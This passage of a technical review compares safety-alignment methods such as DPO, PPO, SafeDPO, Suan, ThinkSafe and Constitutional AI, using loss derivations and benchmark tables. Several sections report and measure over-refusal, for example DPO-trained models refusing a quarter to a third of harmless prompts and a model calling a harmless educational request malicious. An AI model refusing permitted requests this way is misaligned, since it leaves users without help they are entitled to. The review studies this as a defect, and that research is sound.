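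The DPO loss measures improvement over the reference model, so it can fall while the model still prefers the harmful answer. For example, as $\delta$ rises from −12 to −2, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. Yang and colleagues add that shrinking updates can leave the policy stuck with that preference. How much this matters depends on where $\delta$ starts. If it starts at −12, the update weight is still 0.23 when the two answers become equally likely. If it starts at −100, which is possible for long responses because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the weight at that point is below 0.0001.

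The result doesn't favor PPO, however. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the RLHF optimum also prefers the harmful answer when the condition fails, and regard this as a correct balance between the reward and the KL penalty. The DPO derivation above doesn't use their condition. If annotators disagree as often as the pairwise preference model predicts, the DPO loss is also lowest at $\delta = -2$. The condition is better read as a warning that a bad enough starting model can lead both methods to prefer the harmful answer.

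A team could respond by lowering $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model. But when Cherednichenko and Klypa lowered it to 0.01 on Llama 3.1 8B, the quality of DPO's answers fell so far that the attack success rate was no longer informative. SFT on safe responses before DPO is less drastic, because it makes $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ less negative. Yang and colleagues instead propose adding terms to the loss to push the policy to prefer the chosen response outright.

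### PPO and DPO on the same safety data

In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 questions with two responses each. Its labels show which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe. The researchers combined these labels into a single preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

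Two published evaluation models scored the results, one for helpfulness and one for harm. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset. Lower harm scores are better. Each DPO row that begins with a plus sign also includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harm | Safety rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT on Alpaca | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| PPO | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
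| PPO after SFT on safe responses | +4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| + SFT on safe responses first | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| + no pairs with two unsafe responses | +2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| + no pairs with two safe responses | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | −3.26 | −10.21 | 99.9% |
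| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |

Plain DPO trailed PPO by 44 percentage points on safety. Changing the starting model and the data, while keeping the same loss function, recovered 40 of those points, so the 55.4% figure is a poor estimate of the safety lost to the algorithm itself.

SFT on safe responses added 16 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this gain to a closer match between the starting model and the preference data. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe added another 9 points and raised helpfulness by 4.08. DPO can make a harmful response in such a pair more probable just because the other one is worse.

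Removing pairs with two safe responses added 15 points but lowered helpfulness by 5.32. Without those pairs, the model learned only to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, and no longer learned which of two safe responses was more helpful.

Before the last change, DPO scored higher on helpfulness than PPO without the extra SFT, but nearly a fifth of its responses were unsafe. After the change, DPO was almost as safe as PPO but much less helpful. Iterative DPO, which repeats the training on newly generated responses ranked by a reward model, was slightly safer than PPO, but its helpfulness score was −2.96 compared with PPO's +1.69. The results on the original Llama 7B were similar. Iterative DPO reached 100.0% safety with a helpfulness score of −2.79, while PPO reached 98.6% with +0.66.

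These scores come from learned models rather than people. Xu and colleagues kept the evaluators out of training, but PPO optimized a reward model, and any errors that model shared with the evaluators would have inflated PPO's scores. GPT-4, a different kind of judge, also favored PPO, at least on a separate dataset of general dialogue. It preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

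The comparison doesn't separately measure over-refusal. A low helpfulness score could mean that the DPO-trained model refused harmful questions appropriately but curtly, or that it also refused harmless ones. These are very different problems for a team deciding whether to release a model.

### Adding safety labels to DPO

SafeDPO, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, uses the safe or unsafe label on each response to edit the preference data before training:

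| Response marked as more helpful | Other response | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keeps the pair |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the two |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drops the pair |

This should produce almost the same data as the setting in which Xu and colleagues reached 80.8% safety and +2.46 helpfulness. When a pair has one safe and one unsafe response, SafeDPO then subtracts a constant safety margin $\Delta$ inside the loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma(\text{margin} - \Delta)$. In the earlier example, where the margin was 1.3, setting $\Delta = 2$ would raise the loss from 0.24 to 1.10 and the update weight from 0.21 to 0.67, so training would push about three times as hard to separate the refusal from the list of tools.

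Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the optimum. In their formulation, the optimal policy gives unsafe responses zero probability, so no finite margin could make it stricter. The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe responses some minimum probability on every prompt.

In a summary of their results, Kim and colleagues report a safety rate of nearly 100% for SafeDPO, "at the cost of conservativeness". Papernotes' *SafeDPO*, a third-party summary, gives a safety rate of 96.87% and a training speed 25 times that of the PPO-based Safe RLHF.

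Bregman safety optimization (BSO), from Nguyen and colleagues, gets a similar loss by subtracting a penalty $C$ from the reward of any unsafe response. If an unsafe answer is 1.5 points more helpful than a safe one and $C$ is 5, the safe answer scores 3.5 points higher after the penalty, so the pair has to be swapped. A very large penalty makes the updates unstable, so BSO keeps a moderate $C$ in the loss and swaps and drops pairs as SafeDPO does.

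SafeDPO is a member of the BSO family whose loss caps the weight on each pair. The version of BSO that Nguyen and colleagues recommend has no cap, so pairs of safe and unsafe responses that the model has barely separated count for much more. They report that this version was safer and more helpful than SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, again according to learned evaluators. But it needs careful tuning. On the Qwen model, a penalty of 30 worked best and 40 was too high. Safety and helpfulness both fell sharply when the setting that controls the extra weight was raised from 0.2 to 0.6.

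Suan uses the labels only to select pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_c,\,y_r\}}\log\cosh\!\left(\frac12\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

The first term depends on which response the policy now prefers, regardless of where it started. With $\tau = 1$, the refusal in the earlier example has an update weight of 0.99 before training, when the list of tools is still more probable. Once the refusal is much more probable, the weight drops to 0.0003, whereas DPO's is still 0.21. Suan therefore makes almost no further updates on pairs that the model already gets right. The second term grows when either response's probability rises or falls from its original value, which discourages the joint decline that leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

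### How much do these methods increase over-refusal?

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared Suan with DPO, SafeDPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains toward a fixed preference margin instead of letting the margin keep growing. They used eight pretrained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. Each model went through SFT on Alpaca, then one pass of preference training on safe and unsafe pairs, with 4-bit weights and rank-16 LoRA. Every run fit on a single 96 GB GPU.

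The table gives averages over the eight models. Attack success is the average of four tests. XSTest and OR-Bench measure refusals of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. A language model scored helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Helpfulness | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 | 59.0% |
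| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 | 54.6% |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 | 58.3% |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 | 49.9% |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 | 57.7% |

DPO cut attack success by 36 percentage points, but it refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts on XSTest and almost a third on OR-Bench. When asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, a Mistral model trained with DPO replied that this was malicious and against the law. The model trained with Suan gave a detailed answer.

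The data probably explains part of the over-refusal. A refusal normally counts as safe, so in a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, it can only be the chosen response. DPO therefore never learned from an example in which refusing was the wrong choice. But Suan used the same kind of pairs and refused far fewer harmless prompts, so the loss function must matter too.

Despite its advantage, Suan had an attack success rate almost twice DPO's. It's also hard to say how much of the advantage would remain in a fairer comparison. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings on Llama 3.1 using three of the tests they later used to compare the methods, while the other methods kept the default settings from their original papers.

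SafeDPO's poor results also need caution. On Gemma 2, its helpfulness score was only 2.1, compared with 4.4 after SFT, and a low attack success rate means little when a model's answers are that bad. Kim and colleagues ran SFT on the safety dataset before applying SafeDPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa ran SFT on Alpaca alone, the same starting point from which plain DPO did so badly in the 2024 experiments. This difference may explain much of the disagreement about SafeDPO.

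The choice of preference data affected helpfulness too. When Cherednichenko and Klypa switched to HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset, DPO's average helpfulness score fell from 3.9 to 3.5. A team whose model becomes less helpful after DPO should try different preference data before switching to an algorithm that needs more compute.

### Other recent results with DPO

Other recent work also finds over-refusal. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that every safety-trained version of Llama 3.2 3B in its tests refused difficult harmless prompts at a high rate. The paper's own method resisted harmful requests well but refused more harmless prompts than plain DPO did. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), five models trained with DPO refused 85% to 97% of harmful prompts and 13% to 30% of benign ones. The two models that refused the most harmful prompts also refused the most benign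 ones.

DPO can also fail to make a model safer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to train a 1-billion-parameter Portuguese model with DPO, including one that used pairs built from the model's own harmful answers. None stopped it from complying with harmful requests. The model's small size may have contributed, but the paper also points to a problem with using the DPO margin to monitor training. The margin compares two complete, existing responses. When the model answers a user, its first token can decide whether it refuses, and a good margin doesn't guarantee that it will begin with a refusal. A team should therefore generate answers to held-out harmful and harmless prompts during training instead of relying on the training metrics.

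Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, blame severe overfitting for part of DPO's weakness. They argue that models learn the two responses in a pair unequally well, and they adjust the strength of training on each to compensate. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) found a simpler remedy while training a small add-on to make an existing model safer. Using SFT followed by DPO improved safety and produced fluent text, whereas DPO alone improved safety but produced worse text, and SFT alone produced fluent text with little gain in safety.

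No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare PPO with plain DPO on the safety of a newer model. Kim and colleagues tested both PPO-based Safe RLHF and several forms of DPO, but their main comparison used Alpaca-7B, which is based on Meta's first Llama model. Nguyen and colleagues tested newer models but left out plain DPO. They found that Safe RLHF and SafeDPO both made models safer but less helpful, whereas PPO had improved both safety and helpfulness in the 2024 experiments. PPO's large lead in helpfulness on Llama 2 may therefore not hold for newer models or other versions of PPO.

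## How much do newly generated training examples recover?

Newly generated examples close nearly all of the gap between offline DPO and online reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics and instruction following. There is less evidence on safety. In the 2024 comparison on Llama 2, iterative DPO made the model as safe as PPO did but much less helpful. In newer work, one batch of self-generated examples made a small reasoning model safer than GRPO did, in about a seventh of the time.

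### Is PPO's advantage in the algorithm or in the data?

PPO differs from offline DPO in both its loss function and the source of its responses, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, changed only the source. They used the IPO loss throughout and trained models either on a fixed preference dataset or on pairs of responses that the current model had just generated and a preference model had ranked. They trained the preference model on the same fixed dataset, so online training used no extra human judgements.

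Online training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. It did so even though the researchers tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the one safety dataset, the gap at the peak was smaller than on summarization or helpfulness. The comparison also did not account for computation, and the online runs used more of it.

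The researchers tested several explanations, including wider coverage of possible responses and the low quality of the fixed data, and found none of them convincing. Models trained offline were better at picking the better of two responses but worse at writing one. Building the fixed dataset from responses close to the starting model's own did help, and a small team can do this by generating the dataset once from its own SFT model.

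*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two features of PPO. PPO trains on the current model's responses, and it explicitly makes bad responses less likely. Methods that need less compute may have one, both or neither of these features.

| Method | Uses the model's recent responses | Pushes bad responses down |
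|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes |
| Iterative or semi-online DPO | Yes | Yes |
| Offline DPO | No | Yes |
| Repeated rejection sampling | Yes | No |
| SFT on a fixed dataset | No | No |

In their experiments, each ingredient generally helped, and combining the two helped more. Fresh responses mattered most when the starting model rarely gave the best responses. When it already gave them often, offline imitation could be enough. By this reasoning, a model that rarely refuses harmful requests has the most to gain from training on its own responses, but it also generates the fewest refusals to learn from.

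### Three ways to train on a model's own responses

Iterative DPO repeats the following round:

1. The current model generates several responses to each prompt, say eight.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one in a preference pair, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.
5. The trained model generates the responses for the next round.

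The training data changes as the model's mistakes change. If the model refuses to explain how to kill a Linux process in three of its eight responses, the preference pair will probably contrast a good explanation with a refusal. Once the model stops refusing, the next round's pair contrasts a good explanation with a weaker one.

The team also has to choose a reference model for each round. Keeping the original SFT model limits total drift, whereas replacing the reference after every round limits only the drift within each round.

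Semi-online DPO generates new responses more often than iterative DPO, which usually waits for a full pass through the data. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use $s$ for the number of weight updates before the generating model receives the latest weights. Fully online training has $s = 1$, and offline training never updates the generating model.

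Rejection sampling is simpler. The model generates several responses, a judge picks the best one or discards any that are unsafe, and SFT trains the model to imitate what is left. The training needs no reference model and no rejected responses. But harmful answers become less likely only because the safe ones take up more of the total probability.

### Running each stage on the same GPU

PPO changes the policy after every batch, so all its models have to be ready throughout training. Iterative DPO can finish generating responses for every prompt, save them to disk and unload the generator before it loads the reward model. Peak memory is then the memory of the largest stage, not the sum of all the models. For the earlier 8-billion-parameter example, the stages need this much before any text:

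| Stage | Model in memory | Full training | Rank-16 LoRA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Generate responses | Policy, frozen | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Score them | Reward model | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Compute reference probabilities | Reference model | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Train on the pairs | Policy | 128 GB | 17 GB |
| Peak | | 128 GB | 17 GB |
| PPO with four separate models | | 288 GB | 65 GB |

PPO can also run in 17 GB if its four models share one set of frozen weights, but the reward model must then be built on the same base model as the policy. Iterative DPO can use any downloaded reward model that fits on the card by itself.

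The number of operations does not fall in the same way. With $P$ parameters per model and $L$ tokens per response, eight responses take about $16PL$ operations to generate and another $16PL$ to score. DPO on the resulting pair takes $16PL$ more, for a total of $48PL$ per prompt. PPO with one response per prompt takes about $22PL$, including generation. With only two responses, iterative DPO takes $24PL$, but the better of two is usually a weaker example than the best of eight.

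Running the stages in sequence also takes longer than running them at the same time on separate GPUs. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 32 H200 cards and used at least eight more for generation. A team with one card has to stop training whenever it needs new responses. These pauses matter little for four rounds of iterative DPO, but a semi-online DPO run of 1,500 updates, with new responses every ten updates, would need 150 switches between generation and training.

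### How fresh do the responses need to be?

Lanchantin and colleagues compared different values of $s$ on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate training runs for mathematics and instruction following. A program checked the mathematics answers. For instruction following, they used real user prompts from the WildChat dataset and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two instruction-following tests in which a language model compares the answers with a baseline's.

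| Training | New weights for the generator | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | Not reported | Not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
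| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain on each test, even though its training responses came from the starting model. The other half came from updating the responses as the model changed, and semi-online DPO recovered nearly all of that half in most cases. Online DPO and GRPO scored similarly on mathematics, and each scored higher on one of the two instruction-following tests, so for these tasks updating the responses mattered more than the choice between those two algorithms. The study did not include PPO.

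Offline DPO can make both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, and fresh data may also reduce this problem. In the mathematics runs, the chosen responses did not become much less likely during online and semi-online training, and adding an imitation loss to prevent such a drop did not help.

For instruction following, however, waiting 100 updates was too unstable with the settings the researchers used. They didn't report results for waiting 32 updates, a full pass through their 1,000 prompts, so it's unclear how well ordinary iterative DPO would have done.

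The study's results are a good reason to try semi-online DPO for safety training, but they can't show how much safety it would recover, because none of the main tests measures harmful compliance or over-refusal.

### Reasoning models trained on their own refusals

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) address the shortage of refusals with an added instruction. For a harmful prompt, they tell the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its reasoning and answer. For a harmless prompt, they record its ordinary response. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, removes any response it classifies as unsafe. SFT then trains the model on the remaining examples with the instruction removed, so the model learns to refuse without it.

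The method is a form of rejection sampling with a hint. Its theoretical appeal is that it changes the model little. Suppose the classifier accepts a share $\alpha$ of the model's own responses to a prompt, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}$ be the distribution of those accepted responses. For any set of accepted training responses with distribution $q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\log\alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}).$$

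The last term is zero when the training responses are the model's own filtered ones and positive when they come from a different distribution. On harmless prompts, where the classifier accepted about 99% of responses from most of the models, the total is only about 0.01. On harmful prompts, the added instruction shifts the distribution and makes the last term positive, but the model still writes in its own style.

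The researchers tested seven reasoning models with rank-32 LoRA. The table compares their method with SFT on SafeChain, which has the same prompts but responses from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Each cell gives three percentages: the average rate of harmful answers on three tests, the over-refusal rate on XSTest, and the average accuracy on four reasoning tests.

| Model | Before training | SafeChain | ThinkSafe |
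|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6 / 5.2 / 45.0 | 60.4 / 0.0 / 39.9 | 37.4 / 6.4 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 / 1.2 / 64.9 | 49.6 / 1.6 / 60.9 | 22.5 / 2.0 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 / 0.8 / 74.5 | 41.5 / 2.0 / 73.9 | 5.8 / 2.8 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 0.4 / 76.1 | 38.9 / 1.2 / 78.7 | 5.6 / 1.2 / 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.0 / 0.0 / 53.8 | 61.0 / 0.4 / 53.5 | 55.9 / 1.2 / 57.3 |
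| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 / 1.2 / 69.2 | 50.5 / 0.4 / 69.3 | 39.2 / 0.4 / 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 / 0.4 / 67.7 | 44.4 / 1.6 / 64.1 | 24.9 / 1.6 / 67.6 |

ThinkSafe reduced harmful answers on every model while keeping over-refusal low and reasoning roughly intact. The larger Qwen models improved most. More than half of the smallest DeepSeek model's answers were still harmful.

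Much of the gain came from the added instruction. In a test without it, the researchers generated five responses per prompt and kept a prompt only if all five were safe, and Qwen3-8B did not improve. But this filter was unusually strict. It would keep only 3% of prompts that the model answers safely half the time, while ordinary rejection sampling, which needs just one safe response, would keep 97% of them. As a result, nearly all the training examples came from prompts that the model already handled well.

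The source of the responses also mattered. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points when it trained on responses that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had generated with the same instruction. The DeepSeek model's average safety score improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's responses and by 8 with its own. But Qwen's responses also made its reasoning worse, so another model's data can be a poor choice even when it improves safety more.

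### The cost against GRPO

On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues compared their method with two that generate new responses throughout training. The first, GRPO, used eight responses per prompt and a reward based mainly on Llama Guard's estimate of whether each response was safe. The second, on-policy self-distillation, trained the model on its new responses to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy that had been given the refusal instruction. The unsafe score below averages the three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

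| Method | Unsafe score | Reasoning | Hours on two H100 cards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL penalty on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because GRPO didn't use the refusal instruction. It could reinforce only the refusals the model happened to produce, and the model answered most harmful prompts. Self-distillation is a closer match because it used the same instruction as ThinkSafe. It scored 0.8 points higher than basic ThinkSafe on safety and 1.7 higher on reasoning, but took about twelve times as much computing time. ThinkSafe with the KL penalty, which was also offline, scored higher than self-distillation on safety and nearly as high on reasoning.

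This was one very small model, but the GRPO results from Chen and colleagues offer a rough comparison at larger sizes. The scores before training were identical in both studies, which suggests that they used the same tests. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO left more than three times as many harmful answers as ThinkSafe. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, it left about half as many but refused far more harmless prompts.

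ThinkSafe depends on the model already being able to recognise and refuse harmful requests. The researchers warn that a model that has only been pretrained may not produce useful refusals even when told to. A team starting from such a model would first need refusals from another source.

### Preference pairs from fifty responses

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) builds safety preference pairs from a model's own responses. Its method, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), generates 50 responses to each prompt and uses one model to score them for helpfulness and another to score them for harm. The preferred response is the safe one with the lowest product of the two scores. Safe responses normally have negative harm scores, so a useful redirection that scores 2 for helpfulness and −3 for harm (a product of −6) is chosen over a curt refusal that scores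 0.2 and −5 (a product of −1). If any of the 50 responses are unsafe, the most harmful is the rejected response.

The researchers trained three older chat models with DPO, using either these pairs or the pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The table shows the share of AdvBench answers that were harmful immediately after training, and the share of prompts for which none of the 50 responses was safe enough.

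| Model | Dataset pairs | Self-generated pairs | Prompts without a safe response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca 7B | 66.3% | 58.1% | 34.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 7.6% | 3.5% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.5% |

Self-generated pairs helped Alpaca and Vicuna, while Mistral had almost no harmful answers left to remove. On a test of ordinary requests, all three models' answers overlapped slightly less with the reference answers. Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal only for a separate SFT version of their method, so these results don't show whether the DPO models became more selective or just refused more.

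The Alpaca result is poor evidence that self-generation helps, because Alpaca 7B had also generated the dataset's pairs. The improvement more likely came from choosing among 50 responses instead of two, or from the models that scored them. If all the models are the same size, generating and scoring the 50 responses takes about 95% of the computation, or $300PL$ operations per prompt, compared with $16PL$ for one pass of DPO on the resulting pair.

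### Errors in the judge and missing examples

All these methods use a judge's scores instead of human labels for new responses, and the judge may be unreliable on those responses, as Kutalev and Markoff's reward model was.

Repeated rounds can amplify a judge's error. Suppose 2% of a model's responses to a harmful prompt open with a warning and then give the dangerous instructions, and the judge wrongly scores this style above a clean refusal. If rejection sampling keeps the highest-scoring of eight responses, the style will appear in $1 - 0.98^8$, or 15%, of the kept examples. If the model learns to reproduce that share, it rises to 73% in the next round and almost 100% in the one after. These numbers are invented and assume perfect imitation. PPO can amplify the error in the same way, but iterative methods save each round's responses to disk, so a team can read a sample before training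 on them.

None of these studies tracked such errors over successive rounds of safety training, but related problems appeared. Tang and colleagues found that performance rose and then fell as training moved the model further from its starting point, both online and offline. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Online DPO on instruction-following prompts alone also cut accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. The reward model did not measure mathematical ability. Adding mathematics problems to the training prompts raised accuracy to 57.3%.

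ThinkSafe has a related weakness in its evaluation, since Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and scored answers for harmfulness. Replacing the filter with WildGuard, another classifier, gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the choice of filter matters little. But Llama Guard still did the scoring, so any harmful answers it misses would be uncounted in both sets of results.

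Prompts for which the model generates no safe response are harder to deal with, because they are often the ones on which it most needs training. If each response is safe with probability $p$, the chance of finding none in $N$ attempts is $(1-p)^N$. At $p = 1\%$, this chance is 92% for 8 responses, 61% for 50 and 13% for 200. Adding a refusal instruction takes much less compute than generating hundreds of responses. With the instruction, Llama Guard rejected under 5% of responses to harmful prompts on six of the seven ThinkSafe models and 12.9% on the smallest DeepSeek model. For prompts that still have no safe response, a team can add a checked refusal from a person or another model. Harmless prompts that the model always refuses also need a helpful answer from one of these sources.

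## How far do imitation, AI feedback and steering go?

SFT on a few thousand examples can teach a small model to refuse almost every harmful request in a test set, but the mix of examples strongly affects how many harmless requests it refuses. AI feedback replaces expensive human labels, and its results depend on how good the model giving the feedback is. Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. It can take very little computation, but in a 2026 comparison it protected models much less than DPO did.

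### What SFT on safe responses teaches

Safety SFT pairs harmful prompts with safe responses and trains the model to reproduce them. It needs only one response per prompt and no reference model. The loss covers only the tokens of the example response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A harmful answer never appears in this sum. Training still makes it less likely because probabilities have to add up to one, but it does the same to every other response, good or bad. Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous question in three ways, each with its own adjustable score. The last two columns show the relative push on each score from SFT on the refusal and from DPO on a pair that prefers the refusal to the instructions.

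| Response | Probability now | SFT | DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuses curtly | 0.1 | +0.9 | +1 |
| Gives the instructions | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Explains the danger and offers safe help | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

SFT pushes down each alternative to the target answer in proportion to its current probability. If a safe, useful alternative is half as probable as the harmful one, SFT discourages it half as strongly, while DPO does not push it down. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) notes that ordinary SFT can't use DPO's direct push against unsafe output because SFT data has no preference pairs.

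Changing the training examples can help a little. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes prefilled SFT, in which the example response opens with a few words of agreement and then refuses. The model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply.

SFT on refusals alone also gives the model no reason to keep answering harmless questions, so developers add examples of helpful answers. The same paper weights the two kinds of data:

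$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(\text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(\text{answer}),$$

where $\ell$ is the SFT loss on one example. Because these are sums, the number of examples matters as well as $\alpha$. With 1,500 refusals and 500 helpful answers, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the refusals three times the total weight, and $\alpha = 0.25$ makes the two equal.

Refusals can be a small part of the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues in which data with about 5% refusals was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

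### A recent result at 1.7 billion parameters

SFT succeeded in the Portuguese project where three attempts at DPO had failed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* used rank-32 LoRA on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers and 1,700 general examples. Before this stage, the model refused only 1% to 3% of harmful prompts. Afterwards it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The developers read the six responses that their automatic check had not counted as refusals and found only one real failure.

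The general examples were essential. An earlier version was trained with only 200 of them, about a tenth of the mix, and refused half of the harmless prompts in a small test. The developers then ran six controlled experiments that varied only the share of general data. Raising it from 10% to 50% cut over-refusal from 11 of 34 harmless prompts to 2, while the number of harmful prompts refused fell from 16 of 16 to 14. At 60%, over-refusal rose to 4 prompts. Differences of one or two prompts could easily be chance, so the best share is uncertain, but the large drop in over-refusal is less likely to be.

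Refusals made up 44% of this mix, compared with 5% in the 2023 study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Portuguese model's safety training was a short extra stage after SFT on 291,223 general instruction examples.

The project also can't show that SFT is better than DPO in general, because the DPO attempts used different data and two of them used an earlier version of the model.

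### SFT and DPO in two small comparisons

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO in Hausa, a West African language. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on translated safety data and used Google's Gemini as the judge.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Quality of refusals, 0 to 1 |
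|---|---:|---:|
| None | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 human-corrected examples | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| + DPO | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| SFT, with 7,000 machine translations added | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| + DPO | 11.0% | 0.04 |

More data helped SFT even though the added translations were rough. DPO then removed most of the over-refusal, but also the fluency that SFT had taught. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse. DPO may instead have mostly undone the SFT, since the DPO models scored close to the untrained model on all five measures in the study.

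Every model, including the untrained one, refused all 500 harmful prompts. The untrained model often failed to engage with the Hausa text at all, and the judge counted this as safe. The study therefore can't show whether either method made the model safer.

Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, trained OPT-350M, a very small Meta model, on a single Google Colab GPU. The share of harmless responses was 42% before training, 48% after SFT, 36% after DPO and 44% after both. With 50 prompts, SFT and DPO each differed from the untrained model by only three responses. SFT also made two passes through the data and DPO made one, so the ranking is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves.

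### Constitutional AI

Writing safe responses by hand is slow. In Constitutional AI, a model writes them by correcting its own answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed the method at Anthropic on models with up to 52 billion parameters, and replaced human labels about harm with 16 written principles.

The process starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model is then prompted to identify anything harmful in its response, and it answers that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the response, it advises against the hacking. The training example contains only the user's question and the rewritten answer.

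The researchers repeated the critique and revision four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. They then used SFT to train a pretrained model on all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

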